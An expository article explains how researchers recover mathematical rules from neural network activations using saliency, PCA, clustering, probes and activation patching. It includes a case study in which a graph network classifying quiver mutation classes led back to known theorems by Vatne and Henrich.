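# Recovering mathematical rules from the hidden activations of neural networks

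## What does it mean to recover a mathematical rule from a network's activations?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which often develop a pattern during training that nobody specified. Recovering a mathematical rule means finding such a pattern, stating it as a precise claim about mathematical objects, and proving the claim or finding a counterexample. Researchers have tried this with knots, permutations, directed graphs and modular arithmetic. Some of the rules they recovered were theorems proved years earlier, and others were new. The work is partly experimental mathematics, in which people have used computers since the 1960s to look for patterns in examples. It is also partly mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computation its parts carry out.

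### Networks, layers and activations

A network is a function that depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It computes in layers, and each layer holds a number of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function. For a whole layer at once this reads

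$$h = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of incoming numbers, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the constants and $\sigma$ the non-linear function. A common choice of $\sigma$ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. The number that a unit outputs for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a layer, listed in order, form a vector. Layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the vector that such a layer produces for an input is the hidden representation of that input. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used a network with three hidden layers of 300 units each to study knots, so every knot produced 900 hidden activations.

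To train a network, the researcher collects examples with known answers and chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The training program then sets the parameters by repeatedly changing each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, writes this as $d\theta/dt = -\nabla_\theta L$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $L$ for the loss. People choose the architecture and the loss, but nobody decides beforehand what each hidden unit will respond to. Most of the networks in this field are narrow models, which are small networks that researchers train on only one task.

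A network small enough to build by hand illustrates what there is to find in a network's activations. Its input is two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. Its hidden layer has two units, which compute $\max(0, a-b)$ and $\max(0, b-a)$, and its output is the sum of those two values.

| Input $(a, b)$ | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (3, 5) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (9, 2) | (7, 0) | 7 |
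| (2, 9) | (0, 7) | 7 |

The output is the distance between the two numbers, $|a-b|$, which is usually defined in two cases, $a \ge b$ and $a < b$. An output of 2 could come from either case, but the hidden vectors for the two cases lie on different axes. A trained network may separate the cases of a classification theorem in much the same way. However, it will have far more units, and each case need not correspond to a single unit, so a researcher needs tools to see the cases.

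### Why mathematics suits the enterprise

He, Jenne and colleagues (2024), in *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, give "unambiguous ground truth" as one reason why researchers use mathematical tasks to study how networks learn. People may disagree about whether a photograph shows a happy face, but they can check whether 91 is prime. When a network gets a mathematical task wrong, the fault therefore lies with the network and not with the labels. Labels can still be missing, however. In the knot data of Davies and colleagues, the software failed to compute one geometric quantity for 2.8% of the smaller knots and up to 7.8% of the larger ones, which slightly biases the sample towards knots that the software handles easily.

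Mathematical examples are also easy to generate. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, shows how to do this for quivers, which are directed graphs that may have several arrows between the same two points. An operation called mutation rewires a quiver's arrows but keeps it in the same class. The tutorial starts from a quiver of known class and applies between 5 and 25 random mutations, producing a quiver that looks nothing like the original but has the same correct label. The training set has 800 quivers with 7 or 8 points, and the test set has 100 quivers with 9. This makes the test out-of-distribution, and such tests take almost no effort to set up in mathematics. On a much larger scale, Davies and colleagues worked with about 1.7 million knots of up to 16 crossings and roughly another million random knot diagrams of 80 crossings.

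The greatest advantage of working in mathematics is that mathematicians can prove a pattern read out of a network for every case, including the infinitely many that no computer will list, or refute it with a single counterexample, whereas biologists can only gather more support for one. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe research as a loop of discovery, proof and refutation, and a pattern from a network enters that loop like any other conjecture. Some of these conjectures turn out to be false. The first inequality that Davies and colleagues conjectured about knots agreed with several large datasets, but they then built knots of a special form that violated it. They went on to prove a corrected version.

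Davies and colleagues note that their approach needs large datasets, and that the pattern must already be visible in examples small enough to calculate. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, add that the data must be representative, and that someone with deep knowledge of the subject must turn a correlation into a mathematical statement.

### From a trained network to a theorem

Davies and colleagues describe a workflow that later researchers have adopted and extended. It starts with objects $z$ and two descriptions of each, $X(z)$ and $Y(z)$, where the mathematician suspects that $X$ determines $Y$. In their example, the objects are convex polyhedra, $X(z)$ lists the numbers of vertices and edges, the volume and the surface area, and $Y(z)$ is the number of faces.

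The researcher first trains a network to predict $Y$ from $X$. If it beats chance on polyhedra that were not in the training data, some relation probably exists. (Failure proves little, since the relation may be too complicated for that network.) Next comes inspection. Here it would show that the prediction responds to the vertices and edges and ignores volume and area, which narrows the search enough for a person to guess the formula:

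faces = edges − vertices + 2

Euler's formula gives the number of faces of a convex polyhedron as edges − vertices + 2, so a cube, with 12 edges and 8 vertices, has 6 faces. If the formula is guessed from examples, it must still hold on new polyhedra and then be proved. Davies and colleagues concede that older methods of data-driven conjecture would find it too. They expect networks to help where the objects are graphs or long vectors and the relation is not linear.

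They also warn that a rule recovered from a network can be trusted only for the kind of object the researchers sampled. For example, Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, holds for every convex polyhedron but fails for a square picture frame made of flat pieces with mitred corners. The frame has 16 vertices and 32 edges, so the formula gives 18 faces, but the frame has only 16. The formula fails because the frame has a hole through it. No convex polyhedron has one, so further tests on convex polyhedra would not have exposed the failure.

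In the polyhedron example, the inputs are four named quantities. When the input is a graph or a permutation, a list of influential entries often doesn't suggest a rule, so researchers examine the hidden layers. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent runs the whole workflow. To study a neural network, the agent picks a unit or a layer, compares inputs that have similar activations there, proposes a mathematical property they share, and trains a small model to predict the property from the activations. It repeats the check on unseen data and on untrained networks. Once it has a conjecture, it searches for counterexamples, looks for the statement in the literature and attempts a proof.

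Recovering a rule from a network's activations involves two claims that need separate evidence. The first is mathematical, for example that every convex polyhedron satisfies a certain formula, and only a proof can establish it. The second is that the network's activations track the quantities in the formula and that its output depends on them, which has to be tested by experiments on the network. A researcher who misreads the activations may still arrive at a true theorem, and one who reads them correctly may find that the network relies on a shortcut that fails in general.

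A recovered rule is a discovery if it is new to the literature and a rediscovery if it was already there, whether or not the researchers knew of it. The activations don't show which it is, and researchers can make honest mistakes about it. He and colleagues proved a classification of one family of quivers and circulated their manuscript before they learned that a 2011 paper already contained the result. One project can also produce both. Ju and Dong cite an early study of models from string theory in which a linear regression led back to an existing conjecture about the models' symmetry groups, while a logistic regression on a related question led to a new conjecture, which mathematicians then proved.

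Rediscovering a known rule is a useful test of a method because the researcher can check the result against the answer. Halverson calls it "reassuring" when a network has found something known, and "a lead" when the finding is unfamiliar. But knowing the answer can also bias how the researcher reads the results. Someone who has a theorem's four cases in mind may see four groups in a picture that someone who didn't know the theorem would divide into three or six.

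The tools below provide evidence on four separate questions: which parts of the input influence the output, which inputs the network groups together, which properties a simple model can decode from the activations, and which activations the network uses.

### Gradient saliency

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its influence on the output. Gradient saliency takes that score from a derivative: how much would the output $f(x)$ move if the feature $x_i$ changed slightly? In their knot study Davies and colleagues used the loss $L$ in place of the output and averaged over a whole dataset $\mathcal{X}$:

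$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

To measure how sensitive the loss is to each input, the researcher runs an example through the network, computes the loss, and uses backpropagation to find its derivatives with respect to the inputs. Training uses the same method to find derivatives with respect to the weights. The researcher then averages the absolute values of the input derivatives over examples, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

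In the hand-built network, the derivative of the output with respect to $a$ is 1 when $a > b$ and −1 when $a < b$, and for $b$ the signs are reversed. Both derivatives have absolute value 1, so both inputs have an average score of 1. A third input $c$ with no connection to the hidden layer would score 0. But a network that computes $a + b$ would give the same scores. Saliency shows which inputs influence the output but not what the network does with them, so the mathematician still has to work out the formula from the list of features.

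For a network trained on squared error, scores computed from the loss gradients can rank the features only while some error remains, because the gradients are all zero once the network fits every example exactly. Retraining on only the high-scoring features is a further check that takes little compute. Davies and colleagues did this with three measurements of each knot and reached the same accuracy as with the full set, which is better evidence than the scores alone that those three were enough for the prediction.

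### Principal components and cosine similarity

Nobody can look at a cloud of points in 300 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) flattens the cloud onto the few directions in which it spreads most. Given activation vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with mean $\bar h$, the researcher computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^{\top},$$

whose entries record how each pair of units varies together. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the directions wanted, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. With the two eigenvectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ that have the largest eigenvalues, every input becomes a point in the plane with coordinates $v_1 \cdot (h_i - \bar h)$ and $v_2 \cdot (h_i - \bar h)$. The practice is older than deep learning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to a study from 1991, in which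 Elman followed the hidden states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

For the four vectors in the table above, the mean is (2.25, 2.25). The first direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and it carries 81% of the variance. Along it, the two inputs with $a > b$ are at about 1.4 and 4.9, and the two with $a < b$ are at about −1.4 and −4.9. This single coordinate separates the cases without using labels, because the cases differ along the direction of greatest spread. A distinction that matters to the network can also lie along a direction of little spread, in which case a two-dimensional plot won't show it.

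Cosine similarity compares two activation vectors by direction and ignores their length:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, (2, 0) and (7, 0) have similarity 1, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) have similarity 0. Ordinary distance ranks these pairs the other way round, because (2, 0) is 2.8 from (0, 2) and 5 from (7, 0). The direction of the hidden vector encodes the case and its length encodes the answer, so the researcher has to decide which to compare. A large constant shared by all activations can make cosine similarity misleading. Adding 100 to both units raises the similarity of (2, 0) and (0, 7) from 0 to 0.999, although the difference between the two vectors stays the same. Subtracting the mean first removes the problem.

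### k-means and the naming of clusters

Clustering groups inputs whose activation vectors lie close together, without the use of labels. The k-means algorithm needs a number of groups $k$ and $k$ starting centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. Each step lowers the total squared distance

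$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| h_i - c_{g(i)} \right\|^2$$

or leaves it as it was, where $c_{g(i)}$ is the centre of the group to which $h_i$ belongs. The procedure therefore always stops, though sometimes at a grouping that a different start would have improved. And since the researcher picks $k$, the fact that two groups come out of a run with $k = 2$ is no evidence that there are two.

Suppose a network takes whole numbers as input, and one of its hidden units has activations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the inputs 2, 4 and 8, and 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for the inputs 3, 5 and 7. Suppose also that $k = 2$ and the starting centres are 0.1 and 0.2, which is a poor choice.

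| Round | Centres before | First group | Second group | Centres after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 2 | 4, 8, 3, 5, 7 | 0.1 and 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 and 0.7 | 2, 4, 8 | 3, 5, 7 | 0.2 and 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 and 1.0 | 2, 4, 8 | 3, 5, 7 | 0.2 and 1.0 |

In the first round, only the input 2 has an activation closest to the centre at 0.1, so the other centre moves to 0.7, the average of the other five activations. The inputs 4 and 8 then join the first group, and nothing changes after the second round.

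Two rules fit the six inputs equally well. The unit could be separating even numbers from odd ones, as most people would say, or powers of two from other numbers. The inputs 2, 4 and 8 are both even and powers of two, while 3, 5 and 7 are neither. More inputs of these two kinds, such as 16 and 11, would not distinguish the rules. The input 6 would, because it is even but not a power of two. An activation near 0.2 for 6 would rule out the power-of-two rule, one near 1.0 would rule out the even-or-odd rule, and one of 0.6 would count against both.

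Even a clear result can fit more than one rule. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 are all odd primes, so "odd prime or not" gives the same groups as "even or odd", with 6 and the other even numbers in the low group. Telling the two rules apart takes another input, such as 9, which is odd but not prime. The algorithm only grouped the six activations and did not name the groups. A name for a cluster is a hypothesis, and testing it requires inputs that could prove it wrong.

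Whether clusters appear depends on more than the network's task. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) tested whether image classifiers trained only on broad class labels also formed clusters for the finer subclasses in their hidden layers. Recovery was much better when a broad class grouped unrelated things than when it followed a natural hierarchy, and it also varied with the architecture. If mathematical data behave the same way, the cases of a theorem will be easiest to find when they look least alike, and a lack of clear clusters does not show that the network ignores the distinction between cases.

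### The linear probe

A researcher who already has a property in mind can look for it directly with a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for the input $x$, and the probe is a map from $f_l(x)$ to the property $z$. The network's own parameters stay fixed. The researcher runs many inputs through it, records the activation vectors $h_i$, labels each with the true value $z_i$, fits the probe on some of the pairs and measures its accuracy on the rest. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

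$$\hat z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ so as to lower the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[z_i \log \hat z_i + (1 - z_i)\log(1 - \hat z_i)\Big].$$

The loss is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct answers. For a numerical property, such as cycle length, the probe outputs $w \cdot h + b$ directly, and training minimises the squared error.

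In the hand-built network, let $z$ be 1 when $a > b$ and 0 when $a < b$. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ and bias 0 classifies every pair of unequal numbers correctly, so $z$ is linearly decodable from the hidden layer, even though the output does not reveal it. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum matters because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a more flexible probe may compute the property from other information in the activations, in which case its success shows only that the property is computable from them.

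*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that when probes were trained on successive layers of image networks, the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. The paper's explanation is that the last layer is itself a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to make the classes linearly separable. Probe accuracy should therefore rise with depth for the label on which the network was trained. A rise is more informative for a property that was not in the training labels, such as which case of a theorem applies to the input.

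A probe can also accurately decode a quantity that the network doesn't use. If the hand-built network had a third hidden unit that computed $a + b$ and had an outgoing weight of zero, a probe would decode the sum perfectly, even though the sum had no effect on the network's output. A control would also show that the successful probe for $a > b$ does just as well on the raw inputs. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening in the network.

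### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether the network uses an activation, the researcher changes it and watches the output. Barez and colleagues give a formula that covers the main variants. For a set of units $S$ and an input $x$,

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $M$ is a score of the output, such as the network's confidence in the correct class. The notation in the second term means that the researcher overwrites the activations of $S$ with the values $\tilde h_S$ and lets the rest of the computation run as usual.

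The simplest form of ablation sets $\tilde h_S$ to zero. Zeroing the third unit changes no output. Zeroing the first unit drops the output for (5, 3) from 2 to 0 but leaves the output for (3, 5) at 2. So the network uses the first unit when $a > b$ and never uses the third, a difference that no probe could have shown. Ablation also works on inputs. He et al. deleted the quiver arrows that had high attribution scores and recorded how the predicted class changed.

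Zero is an arbitrary replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average activation over the dataset slightly more principled, because zero usually has no special meaning. The choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion. The first unit averages 2.25 over the four inputs in the table. Replacing its true value with that average gives an output of 2.25 for (5, 3), which is nearly right, but raises the output for (3, 5) from 2 to 4.25. The large error is now on (3, 5) instead of (5, 3). In this network, zero means that the unit's case does not apply, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar network cannot know that in advance. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the score or the way the input is corrupted could similarly lead to different interpretations of language models.

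Activation patching takes the replacement values from a second input. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure as follows:

1. Choose two inputs that are alike except in one respect.
2. Run the network on the first input, the source, and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the second input, the destination, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
4. Compare the output with what each input gives when left alone.
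5. Repeat for every unit or layer of interest.

Let the source be (9, 2), with output 7, and the destination (5, 3), with output 2. Copying the first unit's activation across turns the hidden vector (2, 0) into (7, 0), and the output becomes 7. Copying the second unit's activation changes nothing. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, puts such results on a common scale. It calls the source input clean and the destination corrupted:

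$$P = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

A score of 1 means the patch transferred the whole effect, and 0 means it transferred none. Here the first unit scores 1 and the second scores 0.

Both inputs have $a > b$, so the experiment could only locate what differs between them, the distance when $a > b$. It doesn't show that the first unit alone stores the distance for every input. If the destination is (3, 5) instead, the same patch produces the hidden vector (7, 2), an output of 9 and a score of 1.4. No pair of numbers gives (7, 2) without patching, because at least one of the two units is always zero. Heimersheim and Nanda think that patching between two real inputs tends to cause less of this trouble than ablation does. They also stress that a result applies only to the kind of input pairs tested.

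The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore the correct behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary to maintain it. Suppose a network recognises a class of graphs only when units A and B both fire. Corrupting either unit breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't fix it because the other is still corrupted, so only the second experiment finds them. If either unit is enough on its own, only the first experiment finds them, because corrupting one leaves the other working. Heimersheim and Nanda report that real language models contain such backups. If ablating a single unit changes nothing, the network may therefore ignore that unit or have a backup for it, and a researcher has to disable several units together to learn which.

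## How did a network trained on directed graphs lead back to two known theorems?

He and colleagues trained a network to sort directed graphs into classes, examined it with most of the tools described above, and arrived at two classification theorems. The first concerns a family of graphs called type D and had already been proved by Vatne (2008) in *The Mutation Class of $D_n$ Quivers*, so the team could check their findings against a known answer. The second concerns a related family, type D̃. The team believed this theorem was new and wrote their own proof, but Henrich (2009) had proved it 15 years earlier in *Mutation Classes of Diagrams via Infinite Graphs*.

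### Quivers and mutation

A quiver may have several arrows from one vertex to another, but it has no arrow from a vertex to itself, and no two arrows that run in opposite directions between the same two vertices. Mutation at a vertex $j$ changes a quiver in three steps:

1. For every path $i \to j \to k$, add an arrow $i \to k$.
2. Reverse every arrow that touches $j$.
3. Delete any pairs of opposite arrows that result.

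Mutating the quiver 1→2→3 at vertex 2 produces an oriented 3-cycle, a triangle whose arrows all run the same way round. The only path through 2 runs from 1 to 3, so step 1 adds the arrow 1→3. Step 2 turns 1→2 into 2→1 and 2→3 into 3→2. There are no opposite pairs to delete, so the result is 1→3→2→1.

When the triangle is mutated at vertex 2 again, the path through 2 is 3→2→1, so step 1 adds 3→1. Step 2 restores 1→2 and 2→3. Step 3 deletes the opposite pair 3→1 and 1→3, which leaves the original quiver, 1→2→3. Mutating twice at the same vertex always gives back the original quiver, so every sequence of mutations can be reversed. Quivers therefore fall into separate groups, called mutation classes, whose members can be mutated into one another.

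The class of 1→2→3 contains four quivers, not counting relabellings of the vertices: the original path, the path with both arrows pointing away from the middle, the path with both pointing towards it, and the oriented triangle. Mutating the original path at an end vertex only reverses one arrow, which gives the other two paths. The triangle with arrows 1→2, 2→3 and 1→3 is not in the class, because mutating it at vertex 2 produces a double arrow from 1 to 3, which no quiver in the class has. The two triangles are identical without their arrowheads, so a network that ignored direction could not distinguish the two classes.

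Fomin and Zelevinsky introduced mutation as part of the theory of cluster algebras. In this theory, a quiver encodes how to build an algebra step by step, and quivers in the same mutation class lead to the same algebra. Finding one sequence of mutations between two quivers shows that they belong to the same class, but showing that they don't requires ruling out every sequence, and some classes are infinite. Mathematicians therefore look for a characterisation, a list of conditions they can check by looking at the quiver.

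The classes in this study are named after standard graphs called Dynkin diagrams. Type A is a plain path, type D is a path with a fork at one end, and type E is a path with a short side branch near one end. The extended types are written with a tilde. Ã is a closed ring, D̃ is a path with a fork at each end, and Ẽ adds one vertex to each of three type E diagrams. A quiver belongs to type D if some sequence of mutations turns it into a type D diagram with a direction on each edge.

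### The classifications of types A and D

Buan and Vatne, in *Derived Equivalence Classification for Cluster-Tilted Algebras of Type $A_n$*, proved that a connected quiver belongs to type A exactly when it meets these conditions:

- Every cycle is an oriented triangle.
- No vertex has more than four neighbours.
- If a vertex has four neighbours, two of its arrows belong to one triangle and the other two to another.
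- If a vertex has three neighbours, two of its arrows belong to a triangle and the third belongs to none.

Type A quivers are thus chains and trees of triangles and single arrows. The proof of such a theorem shows that mutating a quiver that meets the conditions always gives another that meets them, and that every such quiver can be turned into the plain path by a sequence of mutations.

A typical step in the first half concerns a vertex $i$ with only two arrows, $j \to i \to k$, where no arrow joins $k$ to $j$. Mutation at $i$ creates a triangle, as in the example above, and gives $j$ one more neighbour, so we must check that $j$ does not end up with five. If $j$ had four neighbours before the mutation, the arrow $j \to i$ would have belonged to a triangle. The third vertex of that triangle would have to be $k$, the only other neighbour of $i$, but no arrow joins $k$ to $j$. So $j$ had at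 most three neighbours and now has at most four.

Vatne's theorem for type D builds on this one. Every type D quiver consists of a central pattern with type A pieces attached. Each piece is joined to the pattern at a vertex. Within the piece, that vertex has either at most one neighbour or two neighbours with which it forms a triangle. The pattern takes one of four forms, which give the four subtypes.

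| Subtype | Central pattern | Quivers with 11 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| I | A fork: two vertices whose only neighbour is the same third vertex | 14,586 |
| II | Two oriented triangles that share an arrow, with type A pieces at the two ends of that arrow | 7,072 |
| III | An oriented 4-cycle, with type A pieces at two opposite corners | 3,536 |
| IV | An oriented cycle of three or more arrows, any of which may also form a triangle with a vertex outside the cycle, where a type A piece begins | 6,872 |

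One mutation can turn one of these patterns into another, even though they look unrelated. For example, mutating the 4-cycle a→c→b→d→a at a adds an arrow d→c, because of the path d→a→c, and reverses the arrows at a. This leaves two triangles, d→c→a→d and d→c→b→d, that share the arrow d→c, so a subtype III quiver has become a subtype II quiver. In subtype IV, mutating at a vertex on a cycle of four or more arrows shortens the cycle by one, and mutating at the outer tip of one of its triangles lengthens it by one.

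The counts in the last column follow from Vatne's theorem. The number of versions of a type A piece with $k$ vertices and a marked point of attachment is the $k$th Catalan number (1, 2, 5, 14, … for $k = 1, 2, 3, 4, \dots$). In a subtype I quiver with 11 vertices, the two prongs of the fork leave 9 vertices for the piece, which has 4,862 versions. The prongs can both point inwards, both point outwards or point one each way, so there are 3 × 4,862 = 14,586 quivers. Similar counts give the other rows. The total is 32,066, which is the number of type D quivers in one of the tests below.

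### The network and its accuracy

He and colleagues used a graph neural network, which stores a vector of activations for every vertex and updates it from the vectors of neighbouring vertices. In their version, arrows that come in and arrows that go out pass through separate small networks, $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ and $\varphi_{\text{out}}$:

$$x_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{(\ell)} x_v^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{u \to v} \varphi_{\text{in}}^{(\ell)}\big(x_u^{(\ell-1)}, e_{uv}\big) + \sum_{v \to w} \varphi_{\text{out}}^{(\ell)}\big(x_w^{(\ell-1)}, e_{vw}\big)\Big)$$

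Here $x_v^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of vertex $v$ in layer $\ell$, $e_{uv}$ records the number of arrows from $u$ to $v$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The network has four layers, with hidden vectors of 32 numbers. Adding up the final vectors of all the vertices gives six scores, one for each of the types A, D, E, Ã, D̃ and Ẽ, and the network predicts the type with the highest score. The same weights work for a quiver of any size.

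The training set had about 70,000 quivers. He and colleagues describe them as having 6 to 10 vertices, although the counts in their appendix cover only 7 to 10 and add up to 69,985. For types A, D, Ã and D̃, they generated every quiver with 7 to 10 vertices. The type E class becomes infinite at 10 vertices, so at that size they took only the quivers within eight mutations of a standard one. The training labels did not distinguish Vatne's four subtypes.

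On quivers with 11 vertices, a size absent from training, the network was 99.2% accurate. This figure comes from the best of 50 passes through the training data, and the test set contained no type Ẽ quivers, because that type doesn't exist at 11 vertices. The researchers used the test mainly to decide whether the network was good enough to be worth explaining. They point out that a long list of rules of thumb could be right in 99.9% of cases and still be useless to a mathematician.

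On larger quivers, the network's accuracy fell from 99.6% at 12 vertices to 89.1% at 20. Vatne's conditions hold at every size, so a program that checked them would make no errors on type D at 20 vertices. The network's computation must therefore differ from the theorem on some quivers. One possible cause is the network's depth. Information travels at most four arrows in four layers, so no vertex's vector can reflect the whole of a long cycle or chain. Another possible cause is the final sum, which grows with the number of vertices and may move outside the range that occurred in training.

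The formula also limits how this network can recognise a cycle. Suppose every vertex starts with the same vector and the quiver is a single oriented cycle. Each vertex then has one arrow in and one arrow out, so all the vertices have identical vectors in every layer, whatever the length of the cycle. Adding up the final vectors multiplies the same six scores by the number of vertices, so the same class always scores highest. The network must therefore put the oriented triangle (type A) in the same class as the oriented 11-cycle (type D). This doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the training and test quivers are all larger than a triangle. But the network has no general way to measure the length of a cycle, and has to rely on what is attached to the cycle and how the vertices around it are connected.

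### How PGExplainer scores arrows

He and colleagues used PGExplainer to find out which arrows led the network to output "D". *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, which aims to find a small part of a graph that gives the same prediction as the whole. Testing every part is slow, since a graph with $M$ arrows has $2^M$ subsets of arrows, so PGExplainer instead trains a second, small network to estimate which arrows matter.

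The original network's weights stay fixed. For an arrow from $i$ to $j$, the small network takes the final vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ of the two vertices and outputs a score $\omega_{ij}$. A random number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 then helps turn the score into a weight for the arrow:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. With $\tau = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a score of 2 gives a weight of 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. A draw of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the weight for a score of 2 to 0.45. The randomness lets the method try many partial graphs. Because the weights vary smoothly with the scores, the small network can learn by gradient descent.

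The weighted graph $\hat G$ goes through the original network, and the result is compared with the prediction for the full graph $G$:

$$L = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid G)\,\log P(c \mid \hat G)$$

Suppose the original network gives type D a probability of 1 for $G$. If the probability is 0.98 after the weighting, the loss is 0.02. If the weighting suppresses an arrow that the prediction depends on, and the probability drops to 0.10, the loss is 2.3. Training therefore raises the scores of arrows that the prediction depends on. Keeping every arrow would also make the loss small, so the method needs a penalty on large selections.

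The same small network is used for all the graphs, which suits a mathematician who wants a rule for a whole class. Luo and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, GNNExplainer, which had to start again for each graph. In the version used by He and colleagues, the score also depends on the number of arrows between the two vertices and lies between 0 and 1. A high score is only a second network's estimate of what affects the first network's output, and a later section covers how attribution methods can go wrong.

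### The evidence for type D

On type D quivers, the arrows with high scores tended to form the patterns in Vatne's theorem, such as the fork or the central cycle. This was the first sign that the network's predictions depended on the same parts of the quiver as the theorem. But He et al. already knew the theorem, so they knew which patterns to look for.

When they projected the hidden representations with PCA, the four subtypes separated, although the network had only received the label "D". They then trained a linear probe to classify the subtypes from the layer 3 activations, and it reached 99.7% accuracy.

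Vatne's theorem provides a baseline for the classifier's 99.7% accuracy, although He and colleagues describe neither a baseline nor a held-out set. Subtype I is the most common, making up 45% of the type D quivers with 11 vertices and 46% of those with 10, so always answering "subtype I" would be right less than half the time. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation if the classifier was fitted to thousands of quivers, because a linear map from 32 activations to four subtypes has only 132 adjustable numbers.

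A more serious gap is the lack of a control with an untrained network in the main text or appendices. Even with random weights, the update formula gives a vertex with one neighbour a different vector from a vertex with four, and the sum over vertices partly reflects how often each kind of neighbourhood occurs. The subtypes differ in these neighbourhoods, so a linear classifier might separate them well even if the network had not been trained. The reported figure shows that the subtypes are easy to decode from layer 3, but not how much of this is due to learning to classify quivers rather than to the architecture.

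In the last test, He and colleagues deleted the high-scoring arrows from 32,066 type D quivers and ran the network again.

| Prediction after deletion | Share of quivers |
|---|---|
| Type A | 46.5% |
| Type E | 44.4% |
| Still type D | 8.0% |
| Other classes (264 and 67 quivers) | 0.8% and 0.2% |

He and colleagues give the last two shares as 0.08% and 0.02%, but 264 and 67 out of 32,066 are about 0.8% and 0.2%. The error doesn't affect the main result. The prediction changed for 92% of the quivers, so the high-scoring arrows clearly matter to the answer "D".

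Vatne's theorem makes the flips to type A easy to understand. For example, cutting a prong off the fork leaves a type A quiver and a loose vertex. The flips to type E are almost as common but harder to interpret. Some deletions may leave a branching shape that resembles type E. Others leave a quiver in several pieces, and because all the training quivers were connected, the network's predictions for them may mean very little.

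The 92% should also be compared with the result of deleting arrows at random. A quiver shaped like the type D diagram is a tree with 11 vertices and 10 arrows, so deleting any arrow disconnects it. No disconnected quiver is type D, so a perfect classifier would reject what remained whichever arrow was deleted. Quivers with many triangles are more informative because they can stay connected after an arrow is deleted, and sometimes remain type D. If deleting high-scoring arrows from those quivers changed the prediction much more often than deleting random ones, that would be good evidence that the network relies on the central pattern in particular.

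Together, the type D results are reasonable evidence that the network's activations reflect Vatne's subtypes, but they are not a derivation of the theorem. Nobody obtained the exact conditions on the type A pieces from the activations, and without those conditions the four patterns are not enough to determine which quivers are type D.

### Type D̃, and a theorem that was already known

The team mistakenly thought there was no theorem for type D̃ to compare their results with. Many type D̃ quivers contain two of Vatne's patterns with a type A piece between them, as one might guess from the type D̃ diagram, which has a fork at each end. But a number of the quivers don't have this form.

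He and colleagues ran k-means with $k = 2$ on the network's hidden activations for these unexplained quivers. They had chosen the number of groups themselves, so the grouping was useful only if the quivers in each group shared a feature that a person could describe. They drew the quivers and found that those in one group had a single central cycle and those in the other had two. From these observations, they wrote exact definitions of the remaining families and proved that these families, together with the paired patterns, make up the whole of type D̃.

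The proof doesn't depend on the clustering, so the theorem would still be true even if k-means had put some quivers in the wrong group. The clustering suggested a way to divide a confusing set of examples, and the team had to work out what each group contained. The claim that the network itself uses the number of cycles is unproven, and the clusters are the only evidence for it.

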